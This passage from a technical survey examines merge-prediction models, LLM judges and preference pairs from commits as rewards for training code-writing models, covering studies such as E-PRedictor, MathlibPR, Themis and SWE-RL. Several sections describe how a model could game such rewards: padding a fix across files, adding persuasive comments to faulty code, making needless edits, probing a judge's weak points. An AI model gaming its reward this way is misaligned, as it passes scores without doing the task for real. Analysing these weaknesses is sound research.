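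The general remedy is to choose a prediction time for each change and compute every feature from events before it. Later prediction times allow more features. Islam and colleagues had PredCR update its estimate with each new version of a change, using earlier approvals and messages, and its AUC on LibreOffice rose from 0.86 at the first version to 0.99 at the last. Using review activity this way is legitimate for prioritizing a reviewer's queue, but a reward model has to score a patch before anyone has reviewed it.

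### Human and agent requests in 2026

Pansuriya and colleagues followed this rule strictly in July 2026. They used AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by people and coding agents, and excluded comments, test results, review decisions and later commits. They kept the length and format of the title and description, the size and spread of the change, the repository's stars, forks and language, the hour and weekday, and a rough guess at the change's purpose based on words in the text. The features did not include the author's history.

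Tree-based models reached F1 scores above 0.95, but always predicting a merge scored almost as high. The random forest had the best AUC (0.676), compared with 0.675 for boosted trees, 0.617 for logistic regression and 0.500 for a simple rule based on description length and the number of files. The random forest relied heavily on the length of the description and title.

Pansuriya and colleagues also trained separate models on human and agent requests. They report that merged and unmerged requests were slightly easier to tell apart when agents wrote them, perhaps because agents format their descriptions more regularly, but they give no separate scores. On a sample with equal numbers of human and agent requests, logistic regression's F1 rose from 0.866 to 0.932, which they call a substantial improvement, but its AUC fell from 0.617 to 0.571. The random forest's AUC also fell, from 0.676 to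 0.609, so both models ranked requests less well in this sample. Possible reasons are that the sample was smaller and that the original mix of authors had helped the models.

Another weakness of the test is that requests to one repository could be in both the training and the test data. Pansuriya and colleagues divided the data into five folds, trained on four and tested on the fifth, in rotation. They kept the share of merged requests equal across folds but did not keep each repository within a single fold. The exact numbers of stars and forks nearly identify a repository, so a tree can use them to learn that repository's merge rate. This may account for some of the 0.676.

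Models can score higher when their training and test data share repositories, as Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) found in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*. They predicted which of 33,707 AI-generated pull requests would attract the most reviews and comments, rather than which would be merged. Their model had an AUC of 0.957 when trained on earlier requests and tested on later ones, but 0.835 when tested on repositories absent from training. The AUC of a model that used only the size of the change fell from 0.933 to 0.65.

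Pansuriya and colleagues' prediction errors also show the limits of such features. Some requests had clear titles, short descriptions and small diffs, but reviewers found faulty logic or missing tests. Others touched many files and had vague descriptions, yet were merged quickly because the change was routine for that repository.

### Which features a code-writing model can change

A feature can help rank competing patches only if it differs between them, so the table groups the features in these studies by whether a code-writing model can change them.

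| Features | Can the code-writing model change them? |
|---|---|
| Lines, files and directories changed, commits, tests, code keywords | Yes, through the patch |
| Length and format of the title and description, words such as "fix" | Yes, without changing the code |
| Author's merge rate, experience and collaborators | No |
| Project's merge rate, language, popularity and workload | No |
| The issue that describes the task | No |
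| Hour and weekday | Only if it chooses when to submit |
| Reviewers, comments, approvals, time to closing | Not when the patch needs a score |

*What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (2025) predicted whether projects would merge pull requests by GitHub's coding agent, using only features of the issues that the agent had to resolve. The weakest type of model, logistic regression, had a median AUC of 0.651. These features can't help to rank rival patches for the same issue, because they are the same for every patch.

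The features that a code-writing model can change are mostly weak predictors of merging. In PredCR, the code and text features had AUCs of 0.57 and 0.53 on their own, and Fan and colleagues found almost the same. These figures come from comparing different changes, so they don't measure how well such features would rank rival patches, but they give little reason to expect the features to do it well.

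The patterns that do exist could also encourage odd behavior if used as a reward. Dey and Mockus found the best chances of merging for requests with about 1 to 4 commits, 5 to 100 added lines, 30 to 250 deleted lines and 5 to 15 changed files. A correct one-line fix in a single file is well outside the ranges for lines and files, so a model trained on the score could score higher by spreading the fix over five files. Writing tests would do little to raise the score, since the projects in Gousios and colleagues' study merged 83% of requests that changed test code, slightly less than the average for all requests.

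## Predicting merges from the text and code

Counts of lines and files can't distinguish a good change from a bad one of the same size. Suppose a login page should lock an account at the sixth failed attempt but locks it at the seventh. The fix might look like this:

```
- if attempts > 6:
+ if attempts >= 6:
```

Reversing the change would bring the bug back, but it would also add one line and delete one in a single file. A predictor that only counts lines and files therefore gives the fix and its reversal the same score. A model that reads the code could tell them apart, so it could in principle also rank different patches for the same task.

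### How a model reads a diff

A language model can't take a diff directly. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. An encoder, a neural network that reads a whole passage at once, then updates each token's numbers in light of the others, so that ">=" next to "attempts" means something different from ">=" elsewhere. The result is a vector h, a list of several hundred numbers that summarises the input. A final layer turns it into the score s behind the merge probability σ(s):

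s = w · h + b

Training adjusts w and b, and usually the encoder, to reduce the logistic loss on the merge labels. Developers call this fine-tuning because the encoder has already been trained on a large body of text or code. A larger language model can produce a score in the same way if developers replace its next-token prediction with a single number. Developers can also skip this training and ask the model in a prompt whether the change is ready to merge. The answer then depends on what the model learned about good code and the project in its earlier training, rather than on the project's merge labels.

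Many older encoders accept at most 512 tokens, but a large diff can have tens of thousands, so part of it has to be cut. The choice of what to keep can leak the outcome. For one of their models, Spangher and colleagues filled the input starting with the files that had drawn the most review comments. This keeps the code that reviewers cared about, but a new patch has no review comments to sort by. Even a complete diff leaves out most of the repository, so a model that sees only the diff can't check whether the project already has a function that does the same job as the new code.

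### DACE, CodeReviewer and a misleading title

*Automatic Code Review by Learning the Revision of Source Code* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2019) presented DACE, an early neural model that predicts from the code whether reviewers will approve a change. DACE compares the changed blocks of the original and revised code, taking the surrounding code into account. Shi and colleagues argued that most earlier techniques captured how two pieces of code were related overall but not how they differed. In tests on six open-source projects, DACE did better than the methods they compared it with.

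CodeReviewer, from *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2022), was trained on a much larger collection of open-source reviews. It also writes review comments and revises code in response to them. Its closest task to merge prediction is change-quality estimation, in which the model predicts whether a change needs a reviewer's comment. A change is labeled as needing a comment if it drew one, and as good enough otherwise.

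This label does not always match the merge outcome, because projects merge many changes after reviewers have commented on them and close duplicates without commenting on the code. A comment on a particular line is probably better evidence about the code than a closure is. A lack of comments is weak evidence, though, because the code may have been fine or nobody may have read it.

*Comparative Study of Reinforcement Learning in GitHub Pull Request Outcome Predictions*, which Joshi and Kahani presented in 2024 at SANER, a software engineering conference, used reinforcement learning to train a classifier that predicts whether pull requests will be merged. It did not train a model to write code. The classifier's action is to predict an outcome, and it receives a reward when the prediction matches the record. When a merge predictor serves as a reward, the action is a patch and the reward is the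 predictor's score. Success at predicting outcomes is little evidence that a classifier would work as a reward, because in the prediction task the classifier never has to judge patches optimized to raise its score.

### E-PRedictor

In *E-PRedictor*, Chen, Bao and colleagues combined text, code and hand-made features to predict the outcome of a pull request when it is opened. Their data covered 475,192 pull requests to 49 of the most popular projects on GitHub. RoBERTa encoded the description, and CodeBERT, which was pretrained on English and six programming languages, encoded the added and deleted lines of source code. Each encoder produced 768 numbers, and a further layer compressed the two sets into 30 numbers. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned this network on the merge labels, then gave the 30 numbers to boosted trees along with 46 features of the contributor, the request and the project.

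In a test on random tenths of the data, E-PRedictor reached an F1 score of 0.901 for merges and 0.605 for rejections, with an AUC of 0.854. The score for merges is not far above the 0.864 that a model would get by always predicting a merge, because projects had merged about 76% of the requests. The score for rejections is lower because the model missed about half of the rejected requests (a recall of 0.506), though it was right 75% of the time when it predicted a rejection.

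Chen and colleagues also ran stricter tests, using boosted trees trained on the hand-made features alone as a baseline. The last two rows of the table show the average results for ten popular projects, each tested separately.

| Test | AUC, hand-made features only | AUC with text and code |
|---|---|---|
| Random tenths of all requests | 0.825 | 0.854 |
| Later requests, all projects pooled | 0.783 | 0.816 |
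| Projects absent from training | 0.743 | 0.763 |
| Later requests, trained on the same project only | 0.680 | 0.694 |

Reading the text and code helped on average in every test, but the gain shrank from about 3 points to between 1 and 2 when requests were ranked separately within each project. For Flutter, a toolkit for building apps, adding text and code from other projects lowered the AUC from 0.805 to 0.736. A model can also score higher on the pooled tests by ranking requests lower if they come from projects that merge a smaller share. Angular, a web framework, had merged only 21% of its requests by Chen and colleagues' count and supplied about 13% of all the rejections. They suggest that Angular has high standards, but another possible explanation is that their rules missed some hidden merges.

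Most of the improvement came from the description. In the pooled test on later requests, removing the description lowered the AUC from 0.816 to 0.788, while removing the code lowered it only to 0.815. Removing the contributor's profile lowered it slightly more than removing the description did, to 0.784. Training a code-writing model on this score would reward better descriptions far more than better code.

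Code may have more predictive value than this result suggests. Chen and colleagues limited the encoders' input to 128 tokens, perhaps a dozen lines of code, and gave CodeBERT none of the unchanged lines around a change. In many requests, the input could have left out the faulty line. The hand-made features also included the size of the change and whether it touched tests, so the comparison measured only what the encoder added to them.

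Some information from after submission may also have leaked into the features. One feature records whether the request already had a commit when its author opened it. GitHub doesn't let people open a request with no commits, so if the first commit is dated later than the request, the history was probably rewritten during review.

### Checks, written criteria and trained models

Combining everything in one model makes it hard to tell what the text contributes. In an October 2026 study, Spangher and colleagues instead compared what a program can check, what people can put into words, and what a model can learn only from examples. The study covered 42 kinds of human judgement, from jokes to patents, including whether projects merge pull requests.

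Language models proposed the written criteria by looking at examples with known outcomes and suggesting qualities that might explain why some were merged and others weren't. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, read each request with one criterion at a time and answered 1, 0.5, 0 or "no evidence". A separate model learned from the merge labels how to weigh these answers, so Gemma itself needed no training on merges.

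| Predictor of merged pull requests | AUC |
|---|---|
| Program checks | 0.550 |
| Program checks and written criteria | 0.631 |
| The same after a further search for criteria | 0.638 |
| Combined with a model trained on the text | 0.692 |

The last figure is provisional. Spangher and colleagues usually fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model, but for this task they had trained only ModernBERT-base, a smaller encoder. It read at most 512 tokens, fewer than the median diff contains, so they did not report its score separately and planned to fine-tune a Llama model.

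Spangher and colleagues measure how much of a judgement people can articulate by comparing each model's margin over guessing. Here the margins are 0.138 for the checks and written criteria and 0.192 for the combined model, so the checks and criteria account for 72% of the combined model's margin. The other 28% is the "articulability gap", the part that the combined model learned but the checks and criteria don't capture. It's the largest gap they report for software, but it depends on the provisional model, and a better text model might widen it. Some of the gap might also come from clues about the repository rather than tacit standards for code.

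The program checks that best predicted merging were whether the change broke no passing tests, whether it made failing tests pass, and whether the patch applied and the tests ran. The best written criteria were whether the message explains what changed and why, whether it has a clear structure with links to issues, and whether the change has a single purpose. The first two of these written criteria concern the message rather than the code. The third concerns the patch, although splitting work into smaller requests could also satisfy it. On a larger set of 44,751 requests, the strongest written criteria were more substantial: whether the change included tests, whether those tests matched the changed code, and how carefully it handled dependencies.

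The program checks scored poorly partly because they rarely applied. Test results were available for only 3.7% of requests in the audit of these checks. In another count, 1.8% of requests broke a test that had passed before. Even if projects had rejected all of those, this signal alone could not have raised the AUC above 0.558. Projects rejected only 19.4% of them, compared with 15.4% of all requests. The rate may be this low partly because some tests are unreliable and some changes break an old test on purpose. Spangher and colleagues recommend using such rare signals as gates rather than judging them by AUC. A reward that did this would give no credit to a patch that breaks a reliable test, whatever its merge score.

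Their results also show how much a trained model can gain from recognising repositories. An early text model had an AUC of 0.749 on a random split, which put the same repositories, and some exact duplicates, in both the training and the test data. When the model was retrained and then tested on repositories that were not in its training data, its AUC fell to 0.584.

The written criteria ranked requests within a repository somewhat better than chance. Their AUC averaged 0.577 across 571 repositories and was above chance in 69% of them. When requests from the same set were pooled, each repository's merge rate alone gave an AUC of 0.706, higher than the 0.632 from all the checks and criteria together. The within-repository figure of 0.577 is more informative for a reward, but it still compares requests for different tasks, so part of it may reflect which kinds of work a project accepts.

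### MathlibPR

The MathlibPR benchmark, which Xie and colleagues released in May 2026, tests whether systems can tell which versions of Lean code Mathlib accepted, without some of the easiest clues. All 15,895 snapshots come from that one project and had passed its build checks, so a system can't succeed by spotting code that doesn't compile. The systems also received no reviewer comments and were told to ignore the author's identity.

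Xie and colleagues gave the systems evidence in three stages. In stage 1, each system saw the diff, the full text of the changed files, the files they import, and short summaries of Mathlib's guidance on naming, style and documentation. Stage 2 added automatic diagnostics, such as style warnings and unsuitable imports. Stage 3 added the title and description. At every stage, the systems returned a verdict of "merge-ready", "not merge-ready" or "uncertain", a score between 0 and 1, and assessments of eight aspects of the code, including readability and overlap with existing results.

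Four open-weight models judged every snapshot in the benchmark from the prompt alone. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen3-8B are general reasoning models, while Goedel-Prover-V2-32B and Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B specialise in writing Lean proofs. Two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, could also search a read-only copy of the repository. Because agents cost more to run, they judged only a sample of 500 ready and 500 unready snapshots. The table gives the stage 3 results.

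| System | Ready snapshots recognised | Unready snapshots recognised | Balanced accuracy | Valid outputs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 69.8% | 2.3% | 36.0% | 92.9% | 0.524 |
| Qwen | 48.3% | 0.0% | 24.1% | 97.0% | 0.484 |
| Goedel | 1.7% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 13.5% | 0.531 |
| Kimina | 0.0% | 9.0% | 4.5% | 11.3% | 0.516 |
| Codex | 92.0% | 12.0% | 52.0% | 99.9% | 0.613 |
| Claude Code | 38.0% | 12.0% | 25.0% | 56.2% | 0.662 |

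Balanced accuracy is the average of the two recognition rates:

balanced accuracy = (share of ready snapshots recognised + share of unready snapshots recognised) / 2

Random guessing would score 50%. Most of these systems score lower because Xie and colleagues count "uncertain" as an error, along with any output that breaks the required format or takes too long. Claude Code scored 25.0% across 1,000 cases, but it called a snapshot ready or unready in only about 389 of them and was right in 250 of those, or 64%. In most of the rest, it abstained, ran out of time or returned a malformed answer. Goedel usually wrote an essay instead of the required form, and Kimina wrote Lean code.

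Codex almost always answered, so its result is easier to interpret. It called about 875 of the 1,000 snapshots ready, and 460 of those were. Its approval therefore raised the chance that a snapshot was ready only from 50% to 53%. Its 83 rejections were more informative, since about 60 of them were correct.

A reward can use the score without the verdict, so Codex's leniency need not matter. The scores do need to rank changes well, and the agents' AUCs of 0.613 and 0.662 are better than guessing but low. The AUCs also exclude invalid outputs, so Claude Code's would be too high if it produced more of them on harder cases.

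Giving the models more evidence didn't reliably improve their predictions. Codex's AUC was 0.632 with the code alone, 0.589 with the diagnostics added, and 0.613 with the title and description added as well. DeepSeek's balanced accuracy rose from 18.1% to 36.0%, but only because it labeled more snapshots ready. The share of unready snapshots it identified correctly fell from 3.5% to 2.3%.

The reasons for abstaining suggest that a system's access to the repository affects what it examines. Concerns about documentation appeared in 83% of Qwen's abstentions, and concerns about imports in 1.4%. Documentation concerns were nearly as common in Codex's abstentions, but concerns about naming appeared in 58.5% and about imports in 31.7%. Judging naming and imports properly often requires looking beyond the diff.

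These systems had instructions but no training on MathlibPR's labels, so their results show how much of Mathlib's standard they could apply from general knowledge and short guidelines, not how much a model could learn from past decisions. Spangher and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on merge outcomes from Mathlib. Its AUC on held-out requests ranged from 0.41 to 0.51 in three runs, and nine runs with other training set-ups were also unstable and no better than chance. A much simpler model based on word counts did far better on the same split.

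The likely problem was a shortage of rejections. About 94% of the requests had been merged, leaving only 455 negatives to train a model with eight billion parameters. MathlibPR has nearly ten times as many negatives, so training on it might work better, though most of them are revised versions rather than rejections. In July 2026, Pansuriya and colleagues still listed representations of the code's meaning as future work for ordinary software.

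### Choosing between two versions of the same change

MathlibPR also pairs each of its 3,687 early versions of merged changes with the version that Mathlib finally accepted. This test is closer to what a reward has to do. A system gets one point for scoring the accepted version higher and half a point for a tie, so guessing earns 50%.

At stage 3, DeepSeek scored 51.1% and Qwen 49.1%. Goedel and Kimina produced too few valid pairs to judge, and the agents' samples contained fewer than 15 pairs per stage. DeepSeek had scored only 38.0% at stage 1, so it usually favoured the earlier version. One possible reason is that Xie and colleagues took accepted versions from Mathlib's main code and rebuilt earlier ones from the request's history, so the diffs may have differed in ways unrelated to quality.

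Three months later, *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) reported much better results from a similar comparison. Six language models scored the first version and the final, accepted version of 218 Lean declarations, each from a different Mathlib request. A declaration is a single definition or theorem, so the judges had less to read than a whole request. The judges could search the library with up to 20 tool calls. They rated use of the existing library, choice of automation, structure, quality of the statement and fit with Mathlib's conventions from 1 to 10, and a program combined the ratings. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the accepted version a higher score in 80.8% of pairs. The weakest judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, did so in 63.5%.

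In one request, the first version proved a result that Mathlib already had. The accepted version replaced the proof with one line that used the existing result. Claude Sonnet 5 and the other judges scored the first version lower in every run. Caldwell describes a judge searching the repository, finding the existing declaration and marking the proof down for ignoring it. A model that sees only the diff can't notice the duplication unless it remembers the library.

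The judges in this test scored each version without being told that another existed, which is also how a reward model would normally score a patch. But the result isn't directly comparable with MathlibPR's. Claude Sonnet 5 had selected pairs with significant differences between the versions, leaving out mere style fixes, and MathlibPR applied no such filter. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the most successful judge, perhaps partly because it had picked differences it could detect. Caldwell had also tuned the scoring instructions on 123 other pairs. The accepted versions are in a public library that language models may have been trained on, while the early versions are much harder to find, so a judge might favour accepted code because it is familiar.

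The scores were also noisy. When Caldwell reran the judges on the same pairs, between a fifth and nearly half of their verdicts changed, depending on the judge. Averaging several runs would reduce the noise but multiply the cost, which for Claude Sonnet 5 was $1.39 per pair, or about $0.70 per version. At that price, scoring once each of 16 candidate patches for 1,000 tasks would cost about $11,000. Two open-weight judges agreed with Mathlib's reviewers on about 70% of pairs for a tenth of the price. Caldwell proposes using such scores for reinforcement learning, but tested only whether judges could rank code that people had already written and revised.

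## Building preference pairs from merged code

MathlibPR and ProofJudge compare two versions of the same change, but together they supply only a few thousand pairs. Any merged commit can supply a pair if the file after the commit is treated as better than the file before it. Each accepted change then provides its own negative example, so the shortage of usable rejections no longer matters. The method assumes that the changes a project kept improved its code.

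### CodeFavor and Commit-Instruct

Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, state in a footnote their assumption that software "iterates towards improvement", so later code is often better. Their system, CodeFavor, turns commits into pairs using a method called Commit-Instruct. A language model, Llama3-70B-Instruct, receives the commit message and the code before and after the commit. It first explains the change, then discards the commit if the change seems trivial or unclear. Otherwise, it writes an instruction that describes both versions. It also names the criterion on which the later version is better and rewrites both versions to make the difference clearer.

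This produced 20,641 pairs from 22,469 Python commits, so the model discarded only 8% of them. Liu and colleagues don't describe checking whether projects had merged the commits through pull requests. The pairs also contain a language model's rewritten version of what developers wrote.

Liu and colleagues also built 41,595 pairs without commits, by having the same large model revise a smaller model's code. They fine-tuned four base models as classifiers on each dataset. The classifiers trained on commit pairs picked the correct one of two programs 52.3% to 55.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. Those trained on the revised code were right 55.5% to 64.1% of the time, perhaps partly because they had twice as much data. The commit-trained classifiers did at least as well as the others at predicting which of two programs developers preferred, but that test had only 145 pairs.

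CodeFavor takes both versions as input together and predicts which is better, so it is awkward to use as a reward. Comparing every pair among 16 candidate patches takes 120 comparisons, and the results can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A model that scores each version separately avoids both problems.

### How Themis selects its pairs

In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) trained six reward models of this second kind, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. About a third of their 354,000 code pairs come from commits. The rest come from sources such as programming contests and code with bugs inserted by a language model.

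Raw commits make poor preference pairs. Zi, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentPack* that commit messages are terse, people often mix unrelated edits in one commit, and simple bots make many of the commits. Much of the Themis pipeline filters out such commits.

Paul and colleagues began with about 28 million single-file commits from openly licensed repositories. They wanted pairs for five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, and security. For each criterion, they used language models to generate search terms, such as "memory leak" and "refactor". They then trained classifiers on the commits found with these terms and used the classifiers to find more commits for each criterion.

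Paul and colleagues next kept only commits that belonged to merged pull requests and that nobody had reverted. They also required the repository to have at least 15 stars, 5 contributors and 10 issues. They applied the merge filter to both the benchmark and the 126,586 commit pairs used for training. They state the repository thresholds only for the benchmark, but probably applied them to the training pairs too, since they used the same pipeline for both.

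Several language models then rated each remaining commit from 1 to 5 for how much it improved the code on the given criterion without unrelated edits. Each model received the old file, the new file and the commit message. Paul and colleagues kept only commits on which the models agreed. The prompt showed which file was newer and described the author as a colleague asked to improve the code, which may have raised the ratings.

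Finally, a language model wrote an instruction for each pair, in the style of a contest problem, a search query or a question on a programming forum. The instruction had to fit both versions equally well. The reward model's input is therefore an invented task and a whole file, without the original issue, the diff or the rest of the repository.

### The training loss

Themis starts from the Bradley–Terry loss and adds two terms. Write r(after) and r(before) for the scores of the two versions, and p(after) for the probability that the model, used as an ordinary language model, would write the later version. The loss for one pair is

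loss = −log σ(r(after) − r(before)) − λ log p(after) + μ (r(after) + r(before))²

The first term pushes the later version's score above the earlier one's. The second keeps the model able to write the better code as well as score it, which makes it less likely to rely on shallow cues that happen to separate the training pairs. The third keeps scores near zero, so that scores from different tasks stay in a similar range.

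Paul and colleagues set λ to 0.25 and μ to 0.001. They write the third term with a minus sign, which would reward extreme scores, but they describe the term as limiting the size of the scores, so they must have meant a plus sign.

Take the login fix from the previous section, which changed `attempts > 6` to `attempts >= 6`. Suppose that the model gives the file 1.2 after the fix and 0.4 before it, and that the log-probability of the later version averages −0.4 per token. If the second term uses this average, as is common, the loss is

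−log σ(0.8) + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.001 × 1.6² = 0.371 + 0.100 + 0.003 = 0.474

The model gives the recorded preference a probability of 0.69, so training raises the later score and lowers the earlier one. If the scores were swapped, the first term would be 1.171. If both were 10 points higher, the first term would stay at 0.371, but the third would grow from 0.003 to 0.467. Paul and colleagues also tried μ at 0.1 and 0.5, but these settings lowered accuracy, and particularly harmed the ranking of long lists. At 0.5, the third term would be 1.28 even for the original scores, more than three times the first.

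Before this stage, the models trained on about 110,000 general preference pairs, mostly about whether answers were helpful or harmless. In both stages, the prompt usually named the scoring criterion, though some prompts listed all the criteria and others listed none.

### Accuracy on held-out pairs

Paul and colleagues tested the models on 8,866 pairs in eight programming languages, measuring accuracy as the share of pairs in which a model scores the better version higher. Athene-RM-70B, a general-purpose reward model, was the most accurate of the existing models they tested.

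| Model | Average | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis, 32B | 91.8% | 94.3% | 85.0% | 95.2% | 87.6% | 94.6% |
| Themis, 8B | 89.8% | 91.8% | 83.7% | 92.0% | 86.1% | 93.3% |
| Themis, 0.6B | 79.3% | 77.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 81.2% | 87.7% | 67.1% | 77.2% | 75.5% | 78.3% |

Themis-32B's lead of 10.6 points over Athene (91.82% against 81.19%) partly reflects how Paul and colleagues built the test. Of its 8,866 pairs, 3,455 come from their own commit pipeline, and another 3,289 come from three contest datasets that also supplied training pairs. They kept the training and test repositories separate, used earlier commits for training, and removed training examples whose prompts overlapped with the test. But the training and test pairs were still of the same kind and selected in the same way. On the quarter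 of the benchmark from other sources, scores calculated from the published figures are 94.5% for Themis-32B and 89.5% for Athene, a gap about half the size of the overall lead.

The readability results matter most for a reward meant to cover what tests miss, and they depend heavily on how the pairs were selected. Themis-32B was right on 90.2% of the readability pairs from its own pipeline. On 128 pairs from NoFunEval, an older benchmark, it was right on only 59.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 51% to 68%. The NoFunEval pairs also come from GitHub commits, but a code-analysis tool had confirmed that each commit fixed a maintainability problem. Such fixes may be small and hard to notice in a whole file. The Themis pipeline may also keep mostly improvements that language models can easily see, because it keeps pairs that language models agree on. The smallest Themis model scored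 65.6% on the NoFunEval pairs, so size didn't help here.

Paul and colleagues also retrained the 8B model with parts of the method removed.

| Version of the 8B model | Average | Correctness | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 89.8% | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| No criterion named in the prompt | 87.9% | 90.6% | 82.1% |
| Without the two added loss terms | 87.2% | 89.4% | 82.6% |
| Without those terms or the general first stage | 85.1% | 86.4% | 80.6% |
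| Trained on correctness pairs only | 78.6% | 90.3% | 62.3% |
| Trained on readability pairs only | 72.0% | 76.6% | 71.1% |
| Five single-criterion models merged into one | 77.1% | 83.6% | 62.4% |

Learning to recognise correct code transferred only weakly to readability. The model trained on readability pairs alone also did much worse on readability than the full model, so the other pairs apparently helped, though the readability-only model also had less data overall. Merging five separate models worked badly, probably because the Bradley–Terry loss allows each model's scores to have a different scale. Mixing languages also helped, with 50,000 pairs from all eight languages giving an average of 85.3%, compared with 78.6% for 50,000 Python pairs.

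These experiments support training on varied pairs with named criteria. None of them removed the merge filter or the commit pairs, so they don't show whether it matters that a project merged the code.

### Longer lists and attempts to fool the judge

Paul and colleagues also tested how well the reward models rank many solutions to the same problem. For each contest problem in a set, they collected 40 solutions written by open-weight language models in C++, Java and Python, and ran them against tests. They then measured the rank correlation between each reward model's scores and the test results, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

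Another test used correct and incorrect programs altered with tricks that tend to fool automated judges. The ranges in the table cover the three languages. CodeScaler is a reward model trained to score contest-style code for correctness.

| Model | Accuracy on correctness pairs | Rank correlation, 40 solutions | Accuracy on altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis, 32B | 94.3% | 0.50 to 0.54 | 81% to 83% |
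| Themis, 8B | 91.8% | 0.44 | 72% to 75% |
| CodeScaler, 8B | 87.4% | 0.44 to 0.45 | 72% to 75% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 87.3% | 0.37 to 0.39 | 57% to 58% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7% | −0.06 to 0.13 | 52% to 54% |

The last three models have almost the same accuracy on pairs, but Athene could barely rank the 40 solutions. Anyone who trains a reward model on before-and-after pairs therefore needs to test it separately on ranking lists. Themis-32B did well on this test, and its top ten nearly always included a fully correct solution. At 8 billion parameters, Themis did no better than CodeScaler on either test, so its wider training made little difference.

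Even Themis-32B scored the wrong program higher in nearly a fifth of the altered pairs. Those alterations weren't designed against Themis in particular, but a code-writing model trained on its scores would have many chances to find its weak points. Comments may be one of them. When Liu and colleagues left comments in the code at test time, one CodeFavor model's accuracy on correctness fell from 59.5% to 53.3%. They suspect that good-looking comments make faulty code seem right.

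Both tests used contest problems, which need no knowledge of a repository. Paul and colleagues did not rank competing patches for a repository task or train a code-writing model with the scores.

### Rewarding similarity to the merged patch

Merged code can also provide a reward without a reward model. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) trained a code-writing model to imitate merged patches. They collected about 11 million merged pull requests, after removing those by bots and other noise, and selected ones linked to a bug report. The model received the report and the full text of the relevant files, and wrote a patch. The reward was −1 if the output broke the required format. Otherwise, it was the textual similarity between the model's patch and the merged one, from 0 to 1.

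The similarity reward gave the model partial credit for patches that resembled the developer's. With a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, the average reward stayed near zero throughout training, because the model almost never reproduced a developer's patch exactly. Given the right files, the similarity-trained model fixed 34.8% of the SWE-bench Verified issues in one attempt, compared with 29.6% for a version fine-tuned on synthetic solutions to the same kind of task. With 500 attempts per issue and generated tests to choose among them, the similarity-trained model fixed 41.0%, a strong result for a model of its size in early 2025.

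But code with similar text can behave differently, as the login fix shows. The table compares three versions of the changed line using the matching method that Wei and colleagues used.

| New line | Account locks at | Similarity to the merged line |
|---|---|---|
| `if attempts >= 6:` | sixth failed attempt | 1.00 |
| `if attempts > 5:` | sixth failed attempt | 0.91 |
| `if attempts >= 8:` | eighth failed attempt | 0.94 |

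The wrong line gets a higher reward than the correct alternative. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage equivalent solutions. A model like Themis doesn't compare patches with a reference, so it could in principle score the second line above the third. Unlike a similarity reward, it can also score patches for tasks that nobody has solved yet.

### Is the later version really better?

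Before-and-after pairs are useful because they hold so much constant. Both versions come from the same file in the same project, they usually share most of their lines, and only one person proposed the change. A model therefore can't do well on these pairs by using the clues about projects and authors that many merge predictors rely on.

In these pairs, however, the version labelled better is always the newer one, so a model can learn signs of newness such as recent library functions, extra checks or simply more code. Reverted commits could be used to test for this. When developers undo a change because it caused problems, they have judged the earlier version better. A model that recognises quality rather than newness should favour that earlier version. Paul and colleagues removed reverted commits and report no such test. They also give no result for a rule that always picks the longer file.

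The pairs also always rank the changed code above the original. Wei and colleagues ran into a related problem when their early training examples showed only the files that the merged patch had changed. The model learned to edit every file it was given. They fixed this by adding relevant files that needed no change. A reward model trained only on successful changes could likewise give high scores to needless edits.

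A merge is weaker evidence of a commit's quality than it seems. Themis takes its pairs from single commits, but reviewers approve whole pull requests, so a pair may come from an intermediate step that a later commit in the same request corrected. The filter also doesn't require approval from anyone other than the author.

The main weakness of the commit pairs is that they contain no rejected proposals. The earlier version was often code that the project had already accepted, so the version labeled worse may still have been acceptable. No pair shows, for example, maintainers closing a pull request because it adds a well-written option they don't want. The generated instructions add to the problem because they describe a task that both versions already fit. The model can learn what a fix or a clean-up looks like, but not when maintainers would not want the change, even though integrators rank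 fit with the project's goals just behind code quality.

The same format could include rejected requests. If maintainers close a request with a documented objection to its code, the unpatched file can count as the better version and the patched file as the worse one. Reverted commits could supply pairs of this kind too. Documented objections are rare, so there would be far fewer of these pairs than pairs from merged commits, but they would give the model examples in which the newer code is worse. Pairs taken from within one request, like MathlibPR's, would add versions that contributors revised before acceptance.

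## Training a critic on the merge outcomes of deployed agents

Themis takes its pairs from merged code, but its tests don't isolate what the merges contributed. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct published test of merge outcomes as a reward signal. It uses the outcomes themselves as labels. Two of the researchers work at OpenHands, a company that makes an open-source coding agent of the same name. The team had records of people's sessions with the agent and could see what happened to the resulting pull requests. They used these records to train a critic, a reward model that scores the whole record of an agent's work on a task, including the commands it ran, the files it read and the final code.

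### Dividing the credit for a pull request

A merge label applies to a whole pull request, but a pull request may include work from several conversations with an agent. The user may also have reverted some of the agent's changes or added fixes before the merge. To divide the credit, Wang and colleagues split each conversation into segments, each starting with a user's message and ending when the agent signals that it has finished.

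They then linked each pull request to its commits, and each commit to the segment that produced it. To find that segment, they searched the agent's tool output for commit identifiers. They accepted only evidence that the agent had created the commit, such as git's confirmation message, and left ambiguous cases unlinked.

Each segment can then have two labels. The merge label is 1 for every segment linked to a merged pull request and 0 for every segment linked to an unmerged one. Code survival is more specific:

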